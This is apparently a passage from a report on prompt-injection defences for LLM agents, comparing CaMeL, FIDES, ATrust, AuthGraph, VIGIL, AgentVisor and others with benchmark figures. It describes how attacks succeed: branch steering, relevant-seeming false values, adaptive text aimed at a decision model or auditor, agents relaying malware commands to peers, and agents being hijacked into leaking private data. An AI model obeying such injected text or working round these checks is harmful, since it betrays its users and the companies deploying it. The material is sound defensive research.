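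Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects. When set to miss 1% of the inputs that mattered, it correctly cleared 44% to 66% of those that didn't, taking at most 0.2 seconds per call. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and the integrity policy still blocked every attack.

However, the gain may be modest in ordinary programs. In those projects, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so even a perfect method would have removed at most about one label in seven. The 1% miss rate is also an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can look for unusual text that Sightline misses more often. Even at 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting the label wrongly removed at least once, though the text would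 also have to hijack the agent.

Other systems measure how inputs influence an agent's actions to decide which actions to block. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether the user's task would still justify a tool call if tool results could supply facts but not direct the agent. *CausalArmor* (2026) runs its more resource-intensive checks only when an untrusted passage influences a sensitive action more than the user's request does. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to nearly zero while keeping performance on tasks without attacks close to that of an undefended agent.

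*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) objects that such measurements can make legitimate tool use look like an attack. When the accounts assistant pays a genuine invoice, the email should determine the amount, but a forged invoice would influence the payment just as strongly. So a company still needs a policy that states which parts of a payment an email may determine.

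## What is gained by splitting an agent into trusted and untrusted parts?

FIDES keeps hostile text away from the model that plans the task by giving that text to a second model with no tools. This is an example of privilege separation, splitting a system so that the part that reads untrusted data can't take sensitive actions. An attacker who hijacks the reading part can then influence only its answers. The drawback is that the part that acts must decide what to do without seeing much of what the agent reads.

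### The confused deputy

The idea is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, so the operating system let the compiler write over it, and the billing records were lost.

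The compiler had two sets of permissions, one from the company and one from the user, and no way to indicate which set it was using for a particular file. The programmers refined the rules about which programs could open which files, but each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

Hardy's solution was the capability, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A user who had no ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

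Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The accounts assistant violates this principle if the same model reads invoices and makes payments, because reading an invoice doesn't require a payment tool. Like Tymshare's compiler, the assistant has powers that the people supplying its inputs lack.

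### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied this kind of separation to language models. A planning model takes the user's request and can use tools. An isolated model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary software controller passes data between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planning model can request the summary and tell the controller to display it, without reading the email or the summary. The planning model sees only variable names and restricted answers, such as one of a fixed list of categories, as in FIDES, which builds on this pattern.

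Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model can undo the protection. It also doesn't protect users who paste hostile text into their own requests, because the planning model treats everything in the user's request as trusted.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The isolated model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The planning model will then send the document there without seeing the address.

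### How CaMeL works

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, addressed this weakness with CaMeL, a system they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted version of Python before the agent reads any data. For Bob's document, a simplified program might be:

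```
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes(person="Bob")
address = ask_isolated_model("Find Bob's email address", notes, type=Email)
title = ask_isolated_model("Find the document Bob requested", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL then carries out the request in five steps:

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It never sees the notes.
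2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the isolated model extracts it in the required form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. In CaMeL, these are tags recording where the value came from and who may read it, like the labels in FIDES rather than Hardy's tickets.
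5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then runs the call, blocks it or asks the user.

If an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the program still runs the same five lines, but the tag on the address shows that it came from the notes. If the policy allows unapproved emails only to addresses in the company's directory, the interpreter stops and asks the user. The attacker could also change the title so that the program fetches a list of salaries. A policy can then make the interpreter check whether Bob may read the list before sending it.

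The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning a task, so a company could run a small isolated model on its own computers and use a more powerful outside model for planning. The outside provider would see the user's request but not the company's documents.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add a new one.

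This guarantee holds no matter how persuasive the attack is. If the accounts assistant's program contains only a ledger lookup and one payment, no invoice can make it delete a file, even after 1,000 attempts. In the expected-loss rule, s is zero for every action outside the plan, and training alone can't reduce it to zero.

Actions inside the plan, however, can still receive false values. The table shows what a hostile invoice could do to an accounts assistant with a fixed plan.

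| Attacker's goal | Fixed plan alone | Fixed plan with a payment policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a payment that isn't in the plan | Impossible | Impossible |
| Change the account number | Possible if the program takes it from the invoice | Blocked if the policy requires an account number from the ledger |
| Inflate the amount | Possible if the program takes it from the invoice | Possible up to the policy's limit |
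| Make the program pay now instead of holding the invoice for review | Possible if the plan has both branches | Possible, unless the interpreter also tracks which data decided the branch |
| Put a false statement in the summary for the employee | Possible | Possible |

The policy therefore matters as much as the plan, and somebody has to write and maintain it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will approve actions without checking them.

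The guarantee also depends on correct software and trustworthy tool descriptions. A software bug let some of Choi and colleagues' data injections past CaMeL's policy checks. A malicious tool description could do more damage, since the planning model reads it before writing the program.

### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL's published GPT-4o scores on AgentDojo with scores from their own run of an undefended agent.

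| Agent | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |

CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack, but slightly more when there was one, because the undefended agent often did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The comparison is approximate because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, and its completion rate without an attack has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

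CaMeL lost more utility in another test. *SecureClaw* (2026) used an adapter to run CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 benign tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence.

Some of CaMeL's failures may occur because the model handles its program format poorly. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7, including 5,581 attacked trials in which neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. In 84% of these, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. In 2,823 of the runs, the model described its plans or tool calls in ordinary text, which the software couldn't execute. A model better at writing CaMeL's programs might have completed many of these tasks. These trials are also weak evidence of security, because an agent that stops so early may never reach the hostile text.

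CaMeL also uses more tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report in their appendix that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median task. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens on AgentDojo, while DRIFT and Progent, two other defences that control an agent from outside the model, used 2.37 million and 2.60 million. The tasks CaMeL leaves unfinished would probably cost most companies more than the tokens.

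### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to split an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
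|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate isolated model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers | Change the answer about the attacker's own document |
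| Dual LLM | The planning model refers to untrusted values only by name | Change the values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values within the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

The last pattern protects mainly against direct prompt injection. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search and then writes its reply without the customer's original message in its context.

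Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss how these patterns would work in ten applications but don't measure the results. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, because strangers' messages should rarely decide which actions it takes. For example, if a user asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the planning model can write a loop that finds them and emails each one, without having their names in advance.

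An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because with a fixed plan it can't use the result of one query to decide whether it needs another. A coding agent may lose more still. In the safest design considered, it sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code, perhaps with method names limited to 30 characters, and no explanations or examples.

A fixed plan also gives less protection when its tools are flexible. Suppose an agent that tidies a user's files can only search for and move files. A hostile file could still make it search for confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. Under the map-reduce pattern, an isolated model would read each file separately and choose its category from a list, so a hostile file could affect only where that file went.

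The accounts assistant could sort its mailbox this way. An attacker could get an email misclassified as an invoice, but attaching a fake invoice would achieve the same thing, and the payment policy would still have to catch the fake.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns.

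### Agents that use a screen

Computer-use agents are harder to split because their next click depends on what the screen shows. The screen mixes a site's own buttons with text from strangers. The same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer, so a policy based only on the type of action is of little use.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planning model write branches for situations it might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie notice. An isolated model looks at the screen, and the interpreter uses that model's answers to choose a branch. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan went unused in any run.

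Foerster and colleagues report that this agent retained up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, it was 28.4%. To benefit from repeated attempts, a company would need a way to tell which one had worked, and a failed attempt might already have changed something.

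The adapted CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A similar adaptation of FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model before every action.

Attackers also have more influence when a plan has many branches. They can't add an action, but they can make the isolated model misread the screen so that the program takes a branch that suits them. Foerster and colleagues, who call this branch steering, tried comparing the isolated model's answers with the page's underlying code and with another model's judgement, but neither check reliably stopped the attacks.

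An alternative is to hide the untrusted parts of each page from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs something from the hidden content, an isolated model answers with a restricted value, such as yes or no, a number or a date. On ten specially built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no injection succeeded.

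Those results assume that site owners correctly label the untrusted parts of their pages. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence based on prompting.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent, SA-CUA, that hides all page content by default and reveals only the parts that its rules identify as controlled by the site's operator. Across 160 hand-labelled screens, it revealed none of the untrusted free text, whereas Nikolić and colleagues' method left 37% to 44% of that text visible on web pages when language models generated the masks. But SA-CUA also hid between 56% and 77% of the trusted elements.

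SA-CUA can endorse a hidden value for use, without requiring a person, by checking it against an expectation formed without seeing it. Suppose a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post recommends one. The planning model can name suitable packages from its own knowledge, and ordinary software then checks whether the recommended package is among them. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get an arbitrary package accepted.

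The table compares three agents using Qwen3.8-27B. In the 65 attacked tasks, the hostile text presented a harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Utility under attack | Benign utility, OSWorld | Benign utility, websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
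| CaMeL adapted for computer use | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

The 86.2% probably overstates how useful SA-CUA would be elsewhere, because Seip and colleagues designed its checks around their attack tasks. SA-CUA completed only about half as many of the benign tasks, which came from other researchers, as the undefended agent did. It cannot do some tasks at all, such as buying a laptop that meets a condition only the seller's description can confirm. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching.

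Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead shows the model one page element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't affect the decision about a checkout button. On 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one. The attacks that got through could at most produce a request for the user's consent, though users who approve every request would lose much of the protection. INTACT disrupted only 3.7% of tasks but roughly doubled the cost.

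A well-trained model may resist many of the same attacks without a split. Seip and colleagues tested Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards on ten of their harder tasks. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two phishing emails and sent a sales report to an impersonator. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since its true attack success rate could be as high as 26% (95% confidence). But a company with little to lose might reasonably prefer Opus 5 to an agent that leaves half its tasks unfinished.

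### When a fixed plan is worth the cost

Suppose a completed task is worth $5. In the GPT-4o comparison, CaMeL lowers the completion rate from 83.0% to 53.6%, which would lose the company about $1.47 per task. If one task in 1,000 contains a hostile input, the attack success rate s is 2% without CaMeL, and CaMeL eliminates the expected loss from hijacks, then the split is worthwhile only if a hijack could cost more than about $73,500. If s is instead 57.7%, as measured for undefended GPT-4o, the threshold falls to about $2,500.

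Agents in company networks can often exceed these thresholds, and many of their tasks are predictable. Paying an invoice usually means finding the supplier in the ledger, extracting the amount and submitting the payment. But if a supplier writes that it has split an order between two invoices, the program may have no branch for this, and an employee would have to take over. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the planning model must also know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the design is ill-suited to poorly documented tools.

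A fixed plan works on the open web when the agent knows which sites it will visit and what it needs from them, such as when comparing the price of one product at five shops. It works poorly for open-ended research because each page may determine which page the agent should read next. If a research agent has no private data and can't change anything, a fixed plan adds little protection, since it can't keep false information out of the answer. A shopping agent could research products freely without access to payment details, then use a fixed plan to buy the one the user chooses.

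In a sealed sandbox where a hijack could cost at most $100, CaMeL would cost $1.47 per task and save a fifth of a cent. Even if half of all tasks contained hostile text, it would save only $1 per task. A coding agent would probably lose more utility than this estimate assumes, because it often has to read an error message before it can decide what to change.

A sandbox is already a form of privilege separation, because the whole agent works in a part of the system that can't affect anything outside. Splitting the agent further adds little protection there. The company would gain more by reviewing the code before it leaves the sandbox.

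## Can the trust boundary change while the agent works?

A fixed plan works only if the agent can foresee the steps. Suppose the accounts assistant logs in to a supplier's portal to download an invoice. The portal emails a six-digit code and displays an instruction to enter it. To finish the job, the assistant has to follow an instruction from a website and use a code from a mailbox that outsiders can send email to. A defence that trusted only the employee's request would block both actions.

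The trust boundary is the line between the inputs a system relies on for its decisions and those it doesn't. Several recent defences let this line move during a task so that an agent can, for example, enter a code it finds on a web page without obeying everything else on the page.

### Tasks that need instructions found on the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent keep to its first plan and ignore every instruction in a tool result.

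The AgentDyn benchmark removes this shortcut. It combines 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attacked cases. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way. For example, a bank asks for a code before it approves a large transfer, or GitHub rejects an upload with a message to download the latest changes first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

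CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads any data. It completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the 12 models tested, and no attack succeeded.

Fixed plans might still be able to handle such tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each of the three areas, so missing policies may explain some of the failures. A planner that expected login codes could include a branch for them. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which penalises any defence that requires confirmation in doubtful cases.

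Filters also performed poorly because they misclassified helpful instructions as attacks. One detector, PIGuard, cut the share of benign tasks GPT-4o completed from 53.3% to 10.0%. The 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, which relies on training instead of a plan or filter, completed 55.0% of benign tasks, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded.

The attacks were weak against newer models. Without a defence, they succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o but only 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also completed 71.7% of the benign tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that newer models were trained on the standard attack text. When they adapted the attacks to the benchmark's scenarios, the success rate against Sonnet 4.5 rose to 3.0%. At that rate, if a completed task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 contains hostile text, giving up all the work to prevent hijacks makes sense only if a hijack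 could cost more than about $120,000.

### Admitting only what the task needs

ATrust is a defence that starts with a narrow boundary and widens it as the agent works. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *ATrust*, describe the process:

1. At the start, the trusted material consists only of the user's request.
2. After each tool call, a small model splits the result into units, each meant to hold one complete piece of information.
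3. The model marks each unit as related or unrelated to the task, taking into account the trusted material so far and the tool call that produced the result.
4. ATrust condenses the related units, for example by dropping greetings, and adds them to the trusted material. It leaves out everything else, whether hostile or harmless.
5. The agent uses the enlarged trusted material to choose its next tool call, and the cycle repeats.

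The small model is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that Zhang and Lu trained on 1,030 examples. They inserted either hostile instructions or harmless clutter, such as advertisements, into simulated tool results so that the model would learn to judge relevance instead of looking for signs of an attack.

One AgentDyn task shows why this can work better than a filter. A user with $1,810 in the bank asks the agent to send Alice everything except the money needed for the electricity bill. The electricity company's page shows a bill of $156.90, but it also contains a hidden instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake site. PIGuard removed the whole page, so the agent guessed that the bill was $100 and sent Alice too much. DRIFT, a defence described below, let the agent give away the bank details. ATrust removed the instruction but kept the bill, and the agent sent the correct $1,653.10.

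With GPT-4o, ATrust reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 37.80% to 4.37%. The table shows the results for all five agent models.

| Agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ATrust | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, ATrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 3.6% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 4.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.6% | 0.4% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
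| Qwen3-Coder | 14.6% | 4.5% | 18.3% | 53.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.7% | 1.3% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

The first three models date from 2024, and none is among the best available now. Sonnet 4.5 without any defense did better on both measures than GPT-4o with ATrust, so a company still using GPT-4o might gain more by switching models. The utility gains are uncertain, since GPT-4o's ten-point improvement amounts to six tasks.

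Moving the boundary improved security more than utility. Zhang and Lu tested a version that kept the boundary fixed by judging every tool result against the user's request alone. With GPT-4o mini, attack success rose from 3.6% to 14.0%, while utility under attack fell only from 46.2% to 42.6%. This is probably because the relevance of a tool result depends on what has already happened. For example, a model can more easily pick out the email that belongs to the task if its input shows that the agent has just tried to log in.

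### Revising policies and plans

ATrust adjusts what the agent relies on. Other defences adjust what it is allowed to do.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request. A model reads the request, the tool documentation and some trusted context, then sets rules for that task. Ordinary software checks each proposed action against the rules. If it rejects an action, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else or ask the user. Outside content that the agent reads during the task can't change the policy.

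*Progent* (2025) goes further by revising the policy during the task. After a tool call, a model decides whether the result calls for different restrictions and, if so, writes them. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 76% of benign tasks on AgentDojo but only 7% on AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer. Li and colleagues found that it had trouble choosing the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

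DRIFT starts with a plan that lists the expected tool calls and the form of their arguments. When the agent departs from the plan, a second check determines whether the departure is allowed. This makes DRIFT more flexible than CaMeL, but it still depends heavily on the initial plan.

AuthGraph (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*) also plans from the request alone, but it records where each sensitive value should come from. Suppose a user wants to book a flight and a hotel, and a hostile hotel listing includes an instruction to use a particular flight code. The plan requires flight codes to come from the flight search. The code isn't in those results, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

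Some requests, such as "reply to my urgent emails", can't be fully planned in advance. For these, AuthGraph's planner marks a step as open and lists the tools it might need. When the agent reaches that step, the planner reads what the agent has found and writes the rest of the plan. Software rejects any tool that wasn't on the list. An email can therefore influence the plan, but only within limits the planner set before the agent read it.

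The table compares these defences on AgentDyn with GPT-4o. The figures for AuthGraph come from its own paper, where the undefended agent had almost the same scores as in the first row.

| Defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| AuthGraph | 2% | 51% | 47% |
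| ATrust | 4.4% | 63.3% | 61.1% |

The choice between ATrust and AuthGraph depends on how much a hijack would cost. If a completed task is worth $5 and one task in 1,000 contains hostile text, the extra tasks ATrust completes are worth about 62 cents per attempt. That outweighs its higher attack success rate as long as a hijack costs less than about $26,000. AuthGraph is better when a hijack costs between about $26,000 and $127,500. Above that, its expected loss exceeds the value of its work.

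### Checking actions before they take effect

An agent can also explore freely if nothing it proposes takes effect until it has passed a check. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to attacks hidden in tool descriptions, tool results and error messages. The system derives constraints from the user's request, then rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency. The agent considers several courses of action, and a verifier checks whether each one respects the constraints and is a necessary step towards what the user asked for. If one fails, the agent tries another.

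Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 959 such attacks. With Qwen3-max, VIGIL cut attack success from 73.8% to 8.1% and lowered benign utility from 79.6% to 74.5%. Attack success with DRIFT was 32.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL cut attack success from 58.9% to 12.0%, but benign utility fell from 65.3% to 40.8%. VIGIL fixes its constraints at the start, and Lin and colleagues warn that this may not suit tasks whose goals emerge from what the agent finds. Many AgentDyn tasks are like this.

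*AgentVisor* uses a separate model as an auditor, which never sees raw web pages or emails. It reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and a structured history of tool calls with short summaries of their results. For each proposed call, it asks three questions:

- Does the tool fit the assistant's role?
- Does the call serve the user's goal, or a step towards it?
- Do the arguments match the people and things the user specified?

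If the answer to any of these is no, the auditor explains the problem and the agent gets one chance to revise the call. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentVisor reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 45.1% to 0.7% and left benign utility at 85.0%. When the auditor could only block calls, with no chance for the agent to revise them, utility under attack fell from 66.7% to 13.3%. But the revised call runs without another audit, so the system relies on the agent to follow the correction.

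### More information, fewer powers

A single task can follow both ATrust and the low-water-mark rule, under which an agent loses trust as it reads. Methods such as ATrust seem to work in the opposite direction to that rule, but ATrust expands what the agent may use as information with every step, while the low-water mark reduces what it may change.

Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice on the paper supplier's portal. The assistant first looks up the supplier in the ledger and prepares a payment with the amount left blank. Software outside the model stores this payment. The table shows what happens next.

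| Step | Information the assistant gains | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the payment | The account number from the ledger | Start a payment to any registered supplier |
| Open the portal | The request for a login code | Log in, and fill in the amount of the prepared payment |
| Read the email with the code | The code | Enter the code on the portal, and fill in the amount |
| Read the invoice | The $840 total | Fill in an amount of up to $1,000 |

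Once the assistant has opened the portal, it can't start another payment or change the account, whatever it reads there. A strict low-water mark would also stop it from filling in the amount, so the company has to make an exception for that value, as in the earlier "company network" policy, and cap it at $1,000.

The login code needs a limit too, because a code approves whichever action triggered it. In one AuthGraph test, a user asked an agent to transfer a repository to a colleague. An injection made the agent try to delete a repository instead, and the agent used the code GitHub sent to confirm the deletion. AuthGraph caught this by tracing the code to the deletion, which the user hadn't requested. The accounts assistant's software could accept a code only if it arrived just after the assistant's own login attempt, and let the assistant enter it only on the portal.

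### When hostile text is relevant

Zhang and Lu assume that injected instructions usually pursue a different goal from the user's and are therefore irrelevant to the task. This holds for an advertisement that tells a shopping agent to change the user's password, but not for a false bank account number on a real invoice. The assistant needs an account number to make the payment, so even a model that judged relevance perfectly would let the false one through.

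The benchmarks favour the assumption. On AgentDyn's web pages, injections appear only in advertising space. Li and colleagues chose this because strangers can buy an advertisement but usually can't edit the rest of a page. That is reasonable for a shop's website, but the sender of an invoice writes the whole document, so an injection could be anywhere in it.

VIGIL's results suggest that attacks are harder to stop when they seem relevant to the agent's task. When a tool description included a false prerequisite that made the agent run a malicious tool first, the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time with either Qwen3-max or Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the description presented the malicious tool as a better version of one the agent needed, the attack succeeded 24.0% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

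Wang and colleagues concede that AuthGraph can't stop this kind of attack. One of their examples is a case of the impossibility argument. A user asks an agent to invite Alice to a repository, using the contact details in a file, but an attacker has changed the file so that the agent invites the attacker instead. The runs with the original and altered files use the same tools and take the address from the same place, so AuthGraph can't distinguish them.

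Wang and colleagues don't count such cases as security failures, because the user chose to trust the file. They left 2 of 60 samples (3.3%) out of their AgentDyn results for this reason. Including them could have more than doubled the reported attack success rate of 2%. The distinction may help decide who is responsible, but a company that pays a fraudster loses the same amount either way.

As a rough calculation, suppose ATrust stops irrelevant attacks on GPT-4o as well as it did on AgentDyn, but relevant ones still succeed 37.8% of the time. If attackers used equal numbers of each, about 21% of attacks would succeed overall. Attackers who knew about the defence would have no reason to use irrelevant attacks.

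An agent should be allowed to read a value that is relevant to its task, but it should need separate evidence before acting on it. For example, the agent may need to read the account number on an invoice, if only to notice that it differs from the one in the ledger. It should still pay the account in the ledger until someone has confirmed the change with the supplier.

### Attacks on the model that decides

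A model that decides what to admit has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to hijack that model too. In Zhang and Lu's tests, specialised training mattered much more than size for resisting attacks. Attack success rose from 3.6% to 23.7% when they replaced their trained model with GPT-4o mini and gave it the same instructions, and to 35.1% with Qwen3-Coder, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the trained model.

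Zhang and Lu also tried two adaptive attacks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. An automated method for refining attacks raised the success rate to 8.3%. Adding a sentence that claimed the sources were trustworthy and useful raised it to 12.1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success, compared with 52% at the original rate. Since one handwritten sentence beat the automated method, 12.1% is probably not the worst case.

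AgentVisor was tested against an adaptive attack that contained instructions for its auditor to skip the security check. The attack never succeeded, which is unsurprising because the auditor doesn't see the text containing those instructions. A better test would target the summaries of tool results, which the auditor does see. If a summary included a false claim that the supplier had changed banks, the auditor might accept the new account as a legitimate part of the task.

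Conseca protects its policy writer by giving it only trusted context. But the agent still reads everything, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could work around the policy with a series of actions that each look harmless, such as many small payments.

Progent's updater has the opposite weakness, because it reads tool results before deciding whether to change the agent's permissions. A web page might lead it to conclude that the task requires a payment tool. AuthGraph's planner also reads outside text when it fills in an open step, but it can't add a tool that wasn't on the list it wrote beforehand. If the payment tool isn't on that list, an attacker who manipulates the planner still can't make the agent send a payment.

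## How far should an agent trust other agents and its own memory?

Suppose the accounts assistant no longer opens emails itself but gets a short report from a helper agent that reads the mailbox. At the end of each day, the assistant also saves notes for the next day. Language models wrote both the report and the notes, possibly after reading hostile text, yet the company might treat them as internal.

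With the earlier invented figures for web pages (p = 0.001 and s = 0.02), a helper that reads 100 pages has about a 0.2% chance of being hijacked by one of them. Its report is therefore twice as likely to be hostile as a single web page, and 20 times as likely as the internal page in the same example. If the helper browses the open web and the assistant works inside the company network, the report exposes the network to attacks from the web.

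*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that agents also forward and summarise each other's messages and store them in shared memory, so one local failure can spread through a whole system.

### Requests from another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of getting agents to install malware. They tested 18 models, all from July 2025 or earlier.

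| Source of the command | Models that ran the malware at least once |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden text in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| A request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

In the last test, an agent without a terminal read the hostile document and asked a second agent, which had a terminal, to run the command. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 had all resisted the document when they had a terminal, but ran the same command when another agent requested it. The user still got a correct answer, so nothing looked wrong.

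Two features of the test make the 100% figure less alarming. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack worked once in up to 18 trials, so one that ran the malware in only 12% of independent trials would have had a 90% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 trials. The second agent was also following its developer's design, since its only job was to execute what the first agent sent and the design gave those requests full authority.

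### Negotiating with a stranger's agent

An agent may also have to deal with other people's agents. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) simulated personal assistants that planned a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package by talking to a service provider's agent. The provider's agent made 611 attempts to extract private information about 12 invented users, and 253 attempts to make the assistant do something harmful, such as cancel a medical appointment or buy unnecessary extras.

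The requests sounded relevant to the task. For example, the provider's agent asked about a user's retirement plans, saying this would help it find a home for an active lifestyle. Privacy attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time and security attacks up to 60%. The table shows the results for travel planning.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Required parts of the plan completed |
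|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

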